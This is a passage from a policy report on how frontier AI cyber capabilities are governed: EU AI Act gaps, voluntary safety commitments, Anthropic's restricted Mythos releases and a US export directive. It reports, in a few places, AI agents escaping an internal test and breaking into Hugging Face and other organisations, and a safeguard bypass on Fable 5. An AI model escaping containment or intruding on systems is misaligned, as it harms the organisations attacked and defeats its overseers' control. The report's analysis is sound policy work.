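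Few governments have powers over frontier developers comparable to the Commission's, but it may not have enough staff to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Some months earlier, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The same article reports that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. The Commission can hire outside experts, but many of the people who know these models best have worked for the companies that build them, and the experts must have no recent contracts or shared ownership that would compromise their independence from the developer.

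### The first requests for information

The Commission began with the mildest of its powers, requesting information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the first letters to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the letters on 26 August.

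One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. A second set, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If Mondaq's account is right, the often-quoted figure of 30 companies overstates how many faced questions about dangerous capabilities.

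In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic afterwards disclosed three intrusions by its own models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission then asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said these questions went out on 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* puts the Commission's approach in October, so there may have been more than one round.

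Virkkunen explained the extra questions in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She confirmed that the companies do report incidents, but said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report is of little use when the company has not noticed the incident.

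On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not found a breach or imposed a fine. Formal proceedings could provoke the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

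### Where the Act stops

#### Models not sold in the EU

The rules for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the EU market, even if the model is free. Supplying it to a few chosen European customers could be enough. But if a company gives its model only to American customers, the Act imposes no duties on it, even though the model could be used to attack European hospitals as easily as American ones. The Commission's strongest threat, exclusion from the EU market, also has no effect on a developer that has already decided not to offer its model there.

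This gives a company that is unsure whether its model meets the Act's requirements a reason to delay the European launch. European defenders then go without the model, while attackers elsewhere may still get it.

#### Models used only inside a company

The Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have argued the Act therefore does not cover the summer's incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but maintained that they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

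The official's reading makes sense as policy, but it is hard to find in the text. The exemption depends on whether the model is on the market yet, and an escape does not put it there. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that testing under real-world conditions falls outside the exemption, but that phrase refers to planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory. An accident during a simulated exercise doesn't fit that description well.

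The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 covers risks that come from a model's development, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also ends once a model goes on sale, so a company cannot easily rely on it for a dangerous test of a model it already sells in the EU. The answer may therefore differ between models, even within the same incident.

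The Act's coverage is even less certain for a model that a company never sells and uses only for its own research. The Act's explanatory text exempts purely internal use in some circumstances, but adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Explanatory text can help a court interpret a duty but cannot create one. If developers keep their most capable models in-house for longer, more of the danger will come from models that the Act may not cover.

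#### Military and intelligence use

The Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells the same model to banks and to an intelligence agency still has to assess it, although the agency's own use is exempt. A version built only for the agency would fall outside the Act, and governments are among the customers most likely to want a model with its safeguards against use in hacking removed.

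#### Countries outside the EU

The Act requires a company to assess systemic risks to the EU and report incidents to EU authorities, but it does not require anyone to warn a Kenyan hospital. Kenya might still benefit, because a company that builds better safeguards for Europe will often find it cheaper to use them everywhere. But Kenya has no say in what those safeguards are and no right to the test results.

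### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation behind the Budapest Convention, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel were among the first to sign, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and none had ratified it by mid-2025. States that did not help negotiate it, such as China, can join only by invitation after it takes effect.

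The Council of Europe convention covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires governments to identify and reduce risks to all three throughout an AI system's life, and to consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. It sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities and has no specific rules on hacking. An attack that shuts down a hospital could interfere with human rights, but each government would have to decide what that means for AI developers.

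Negotiators disagreed over how the convention should apply to private companies. Under the compromise, each state must apply it in full to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, the state need only "address" the risks, and it can choose to do so by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". A government could plausibly argue that its existing computer-crime law, together with voluntary promises from companies, meets this requirement.

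The Council of Europe convention does not cover national defence, and states do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. Governments treat offensive cyber operations as a matter of national security, so the convention would rarely apply to a state's own use of a hacking model.

The Council of Europe convention is clearer than the AI Act on internal testing. It excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital would fit that exception much more naturally than anything in the EU's exemption. But the convention leaves enforcement to each state, and no international body could fine the developer.

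### What companies have promised

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds. By March 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

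Those frameworks gave outsiders standards to check the companies against. Without the definition of "Critical" cyber capability in OpenAI's framework, for example, the public would have had no stated standard for judging Astra. But the companies kept the right to change the frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

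Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced the pledge in its original 2023 policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what it was building. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

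There is a reasonable case for the change. If one careful company stops and the others don't, a less careful company will soon have the most capable model, and the world may be no safer. But frontier developers are rarely far ahead of one another, as OpenAI showed by quickly catching up with Mythos Preview, so the condition for a pause may hardly ever be met. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for competition. Nobody has the authority to rule on whether Anthropic broke that promise.

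Anthropic has signed the EU Code, which still requires it not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable. Part of the voluntary promise Anthropic gave up therefore still applies in the EU, as a way of complying with the law. Anthropic defines "unacceptable", but the AI Office can ask it to explain.

The most recent promise is a White House accord that Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). An outside auditor might well find problems that a company has missed, but the accord gives nobody a legal remedy if the company ignores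 the findings. Foreign governments are not parties to the accord.

### Speed and expertise against the record

Defenders of voluntary rules first cite their speed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, by which time the models had changed greatly. A company can add a new test to its framework within days. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, called for a balance between safety and innovation, according to *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit* in The Straits Times.

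The same flexibility let OpenAI and Anthropic loosen their commitments while their models were becoming more dangerous. Companies are most likely to weaken such commitments when competition is most intense, which is when other countries most need companies to keep them. Virkkunen told reporters in Dublin that competition was so intense that companies were not investing enough time and resources in testing their models.

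The argument from expertise is stronger. Developers know their models better than any regulator does, and they have the records. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found its three intrusions that way, according to Hardwareluxx. An office with a few dozen evaluators would struggle to do the same for every developer. But Anthropic looked for the intrusions only after a competitor's failure had become public, which was too late to prevent the harm to the three organisations.

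The AI Act still relies on companies' expertise at almost every step, from the risk levels they set to the incidents they report, but it lets an outsider demand the records and penalise a false answer. Some in the industry now want more of this oversight. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Dublin summit that AI providers should face mandatory incident reporting, and complained that there were more safety rules for a carton of milk than for AI.

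## How Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided for itself who could use Claude Mythos Preview, because neither the EU AI Act nor any treaty requires a developer to share a model with the people who have to defend against it. The company chose differential access, which means giving a capable model to selected defenders earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than to the public. Most of the countries whose security the decision affected had no say in it.

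### The announcement of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model and a programme for using it defensively. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, video software built into many other programs. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

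Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. The company worried most about the model's ability to turn a flaw into part of an exploit and then combine several parts into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's security testers, gives this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

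Project Glasswing had 12 named launch partners, including Anthropic. The others were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, all based in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Participants used the model to search their own code and open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

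The announcement also called for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, although the software Anthropic was setting out to protect is used worldwide. It suggested that an independent body might one day take over this kind of work.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many work in power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, though it did not call this a minimum. Choosing partners by the number of people they protect makes sense when places are limited, but it puts small countries at a disadvantage. Kenya has well under 100 million people, so an attack on software used only in Kenya could not affect that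 many.

### Which governments and regulators got in

Foreign governments and regulators gained access or information one at a time:

- **United States.** Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials when it announced it. Several federal agencies tested it even though President Trump had told them to stop using the company's technology, Just Security reported.
- **United Kingdom.** AISI had the model early enough to publish its evaluation in April. British banks got access at the end of that month, according to Computer Weekly.
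- **Financial Stability Board (FSB).** The FSB brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 18 May Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic would brief it at the request of its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England. This gave members information about the model, but did not let them use it.
- **European Union.** The EU had to negotiate. By 3 June it had said that Anthropic had offered access, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and NATO had received it.

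Anthropic did not say which countries its new partners came from. Some may have been outside Europe and North America, so Chatham House was slightly too sweeping when it described the rest of the world as excluded. But even if the new partners came from 30 countries, more than 160 of the UN's 193 members had no participating organisation. Just Security expected Chinese and Russian companies to get no early access.

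Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The Trump administration also had influence over who got access, and before the June expansion it had reportedly resisted a plan to admit another 70 organisations. Foreign defenders therefore already depended on the US government's goodwill when a US export directive interrupted access to the model's successor, Mythos 5, later in June.

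Access has since become much easier to apply for. In August Anthropic widened defenders' access to Mythos 5 and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, which Thailand's national response team publicised in ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October the company introduced three levels of access to its newest models, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

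| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Handling incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank payments | Organisations | None |

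Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized level "in collaboration with the US government". The company says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need that level. But a central bank in Africa that wanted Specialized access to test its payment system would need approval from an American company, after a review involving the US government.

The conditions at the Red Team level also favour organisations that are already well defended. An in-house testing team must show evidence of its members' skills and of an established security programme, such as a recognised certificate. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but a health ministry with two security staff would struggle to meet them.

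### OpenAI's restricted releases

Shortly after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI gave a limited group access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. It granted the European Commission access and offered "trusted access" to security professionals whose identity and work it had checked. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 was available to the public, with safeguards.

OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

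A defender without special access could use the public GPT-5.5 to review code, even if it would not write exploits, but under Anthropic's first approach could not use Mythos Preview at all. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as a bet that attacks will grow anyway, so many defenders should get tools quickly.

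By June Anthropic had moved closer to this approach, releasing Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and keeping Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Such safeguards cannot easily distinguish attackers from defenders. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 might also turn away some legitimate security work.

### Counting the flaws and the patches

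The *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May, published well within the promised 90 days, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a little over a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic withheld most of the details so that attackers could not exploit the flaws before they were patched. This is normal practice, but it means outsiders cannot check the total.

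The evidence from Firefox is better because its maker, Mozilla, publishes its fixes. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for a single version of the browser. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), shows that monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after the model's announcement.

For open-source software, Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On 2 November it stood as follows:

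| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models, including Mythos Preview | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws. The share of real flaws patched is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without outside review may be false alarms. But finding flaws is no longer the slowest step. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

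Anthropic also acknowledges that it has not yet reported many confirmed software flaws, because it and the firms lack the capacity. It therefore holds a list of weaknesses in software around the world that the maintainers don't know about, which would be extremely valuable to a thief.

#### Who checked the numbers

Six outside security firms reproduce the flaws and judge whether they are real. Their check is useful but not fully independent, because Anthropic engaged them. Their count of real flaws also includes duplicates and bugs that a maintainer may never fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the affected code. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which will later let anyone confirm that the company has not rewritten it but cannot show whether the flaw was serious.

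In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but objected to having to take Anthropic's word for them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called it a big problem that the company would not release details and found it strange that almost nothing had a patch.

About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's headline numbers with its list of individual findings. Anthropic's headline figure was 421 patched flaws, but the list showed only 202. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but his comparison uses Anthropic's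 own data.

Some of his doubts proved justified. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates. Even by Garrity's lower count, maintainers had fixed about 200 real flaws in 113 projects. There is little doubt that the models find real weaknesses, but Anthropic's early claims about how many were severe look inflated.

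### Why a head start can protect everyone

The case for differential access depends on shared software. A Kenyan hospital and JPMorganChase may both run Linux, and when Linux's maintainers fix a flaw, the hospital can install the same patch as the bank for free. Anthropic's published list of flaws includes one in DHIS2, an open-source system that health ministries in many developing countries use to manage health data. The ministries could benefit from that discovery without having access to a Claude model.

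A few hundred organisations maintain much of the code everybody else depends on, so giving them the model first probably prevents more harm than giving it to the same number of hospitals. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a company that finds a flaw in shared code gets only part of the benefit, because other users become safer too. Without help, companies would therefore search too little, and free credits partly correct this.

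The alternatives to limited access look worse in the short run. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have used its exploits while defenders were still writing patches. Giving it to nobody would have left the flaws in place for the next capable model to find. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and those companies might release theirs without safeguards.

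### What a late patch costs

A public patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed and work out where the flaw was.

In a hypothetical example, a company with access to a frontier model finds a flaw on day 0 and publishes a patch on day 30. By day 33, attackers have studied the patch and built an exploit. Country A installs the patch on day 32, before the exploit exists, so it is not exposed. Country B installs it on day 90 and is exposed for 57 days.

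Now suppose that the attackers have a better model and build the exploit on the day the patch appears:

| | Patch installed | Exposure if exploit ready on day 33 | Exposure if exploit ready on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Day 32 | None | 2 days |
| Country B | Day 90 | 57 days | 60 days |

Faster exploits leave B exposed for only three more days, because it was already badly exposed. They hurt A more in relative terms, since patching within two days is no longer enough.

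In reality, a country's thousands of organisations patch at different times, and some never do. Access to a frontier model would help some of them more than others. If B's hospitals patch late because they don't know which machines are affected or have no one to test the patch, a model could shorten the delay. It would do little for a hospital that cannot afford to replace a scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues patches.

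Unequal access also matters before day 30, because the company that found the flaw can protect its own systems immediately while everyone else waits for the patch. Some software never gets examined, because no Glasswing partner has a commercial reason to search, for example, a tax system that only one small country uses. An attacker with a capable model might still search it.

#### The WannaCry attack

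The 2017 WannaCry attack shows how much damage can result when patches are installed late. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited on 14 March 2017, 59 days before the attack began on 12 May. According to Chatham House, the worm still disrupted hospitals across England and affected more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to switch it off. Weeks later, another attack, NotPetya, used the same flaw to spread, among other methods.

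Late patching is also a problem in rich countries with capable cybersecurity agencies, such as England. WannaCry harmed hospitals there using a powerful exploit that an allied government had kept to itself and that had leaked online in April 2017. The exploit is widely attributed to the US National Security Agency.

### Warnings from financial regulators

Central banks and financial regulators reacted quickly to Mythos Preview because banks everywhere rely on the same software, cloud services and payment networks. Within two weeks of the announcement, the FSB was gathering information about the model from its members, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem said officials had "work to do" to compare the danger with other threats to the financial system.

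The IMF warned on 7 May that one flaw could hit many institutions at once. If several banks could not make payments on the same day, customers might lose confidence in banks that nobody had attacked. The IMF thought that keeping the models restricted would help only temporarily, and urged banks to limit how far a successful attack could spread and to practise recovering from one.

By August, cyber risk was the FSB's most immediate concern about frontier AI. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned that frontier models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. He was particularly worried about "highly concentrated third-party service providers", the few technology companies on which many banks depend (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

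According to FSB (2026), Bailey asked governments to support safe and responsible model releases as a priority. The FSB can coordinate regulators and make recommendations, but it cannot order Anthropic to delay a release or give another central bank access. Its regional groups connect it with about 70 non-member jurisdictions, so it could at least share what it learns with them.

#### Countries with fewer resources

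Like the UN's scientific panel, the IMF considers emerging and developing economies disproportionately exposed, and it adds that attackers look for weak targets. The reasoning is plausible, but the IMF's analysis gives no figures on how quickly different countries patch, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The warning did reach the countries concerned. In Pakistan, Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026) reported the warning alongside a statement by the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, that the global financial system was not ready.

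Channel Africa, a South African broadcaster, applied the warning to Africa, where digital financial services are growing fast and depend heavily on foreign technology. In a country where many people keep their savings on their phones, an attack on one payment company could quickly leave those people unable to buy food. Brazil and Thailand showed at the UN's July session that they share the concern.

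Central banks in poorer countries also have a more basic problem. Chatham House argues that most decision-makers lack the data, tools and networks to prepare for a crisis. Kenya belongs to a loose international network of governments that share information about AI risks. This gives it one source of advice, but not the ability to scan its own systems.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

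Attackers have long had an advantage because, as Aldasoro and colleagues put it, a defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. If AI makes searching for weaknesses easier for both sides by the same amount, the attacker may still gain more. Attacks also suit AI models well because they proceed in steps, and the model can use the target's responses, such as error messages, to check whether each step worked. Aldasoro and colleagues cite 2025 work by Potter and colleagues, who argue that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders.

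The cost of an attack also matters. Aldasoro and colleagues assume that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. That would cost roughly $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, but could cost as little as $50 to $100 with some cheaper models.

These prices are per attempt, and many attempts fail. AISI gave Mythos Preview the same number of tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. At its success rate of 3 in 10, a completed attack would cost about $17,000 to $33,000. Paying $50 per attempt saves nothing if the model never succeeds. But prices fall quickly, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on Zero Energy shows.

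Defenders have advantages too. They can search a program for flaws before releasing it, and nobody will have to patch the ones they remove then. They have the source code, which outsiders often lack, and they can use the same feedback from failed attacks to improve their systems. The rise in Firefox fixes shows that a well-organised defender can act on what a model finds.

Critical flaws entered the main US vulnerability database at about 10 a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. The increase could mean that defenders are finding and reporting more flaws, that attackers have more to exploit, or both. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the growth of the software industry also affects the numbers.

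The disagreement is partly about timing. Three security organisations expect attackers to overwhelm many defenders in the near term, according to a joint report cited by CyberScoop. Anthropic accepts that this period is dangerous, but hopes AI will eventually make software so much safer that defenders have a permanent advantage. Both could be right, and the outcome may also differ between defenders. Mozilla, which has its own engineers and automatic updates, may gain an advantage over attackers while a hospital running old software falls further behind them. This possibility is a reason to worry about who has access, even if AI helps defenders on average.

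### Whether wider access would spread the danger

A serious argument for keeping the group small is that every additional user might misuse the model or have their account stolen by a criminal. At least one group has already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, Just Security reported. The countries most in need of help may also have the weakest protection against such thefts. And a government that asks for the model to defend its hospitals could use it to break into a neighbour's ministries or a journalist's phone.

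This argument was strongest in April 2026, when Anthropic had no adequate safeguards and few others had a comparable model. It weakens as other developers catch up, which OpenAI soon did. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months. Once criminals can get similar capabilities elsewhere, denying access to a Kenyan hospital does little to keep those capabilities from criminals, and it leaves the hospital without a model for its own defence.

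Developers can also provide access in less risky ways than handing over an unrestricted model. Because the developer controls the servers the model runs on, it can monitor how people use the model and cut off an account. Anthropic already lets approved security firms use its models on behalf of customers. These customers never instruct the model and receive only a finished report that the firm's staff have reviewed. A Kenyan hospital could have its systems checked this way without anyone in Kenya being able to tell the model to write an exploit.

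Such a service would still cost money, and the hospital would have to show a foreign firm where its defences are weakest. The hospital would also lose the service if Anthropic or the US government withdrew the firm's access, a risk that proposals for guaranteed access are meant to address.

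## The US export directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5, its public model, or Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days and showed other governments that the US could take away a defensive tool within hours.

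### The executive order ten days earlier

On 2 June President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber skills to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

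An earlier draft called for a 90-day review, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period because companies could take part without delaying releases.

The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and patches distributed. Hospitals abroad might benefit from the patches, but the help with tools is for American organisations. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Officials finalised the testing framework in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, as CBS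 News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Three letters in 18 days

The dispute began when a company, reportedly Amazon, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

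Accounts of the letter differ on how much it explained. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, found that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick cited possible misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. These accounts could both be right if the letter named a danger but gave no evidence for it. That would also fit the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), in which Anthropic complains that the letter lacked specific details.

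| Letter | What it changed | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign national | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Exemption for listed partners and for foreign staff of those partners and Anthropic | Back for the listed partners | Still off |
| 30 June | No licence needed for either model | Free of the licence requirement | Back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards |

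Anthropic described the partners on the list as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Alongside the exemption, and perhaps in return for it, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing these models. The letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), then ended the licence requirement altogether.

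### How an export law reached a running model

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, normally restricts a technology by adding it to a public list. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company without public consultation. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's home country.

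Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

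Treating the use of a model as an export was also new, since a customer abroad receives only the model's answers, not its weights. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

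The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might have been trying to control:

1. **The weights.** They fit export law best, but a control on them would not affect ordinary customers. It would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards.
2. **Dangerous answers.** An answer that helps someone build an attack tool could count as controlled technology.
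3. **All use of the model.** This is the hardest to justify. The government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

Rozenshtein still considers the government's authority plausible. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but the government withdrew the licence requirement within weeks, so a court may never decide whether it had that authority.

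#### The AI Diffusion rule of 2025

The United States had tried to control models once before. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which covered advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. The two measures had little in common:

| | Diffusion rule | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Published regulation, open for comment | Letter to one company |
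| What needed a licence | Exporting a model's weights | Giving any foreigner access to two named models |
| Threshold | At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None published |
| Allies | Approval presumed for 18 | No exception |
| Customers using a model online | Not covered | Covered |

Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists the 18 destinations, which include Japan, the United Kingdom and much of western Europe. BIS would normally have refused a licence for other destinations. Kenya would have had trouble getting the weights of a top American model, but a Kenyan hospital could have kept using the model over the internet. The rule also exempted published weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS believed when it issued the rule that no existing model met the criteria.

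Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal took another 18 months, so when BIS wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, it still had a detailed rule in place that it had said it would not enforce.

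### The case for acting quickly

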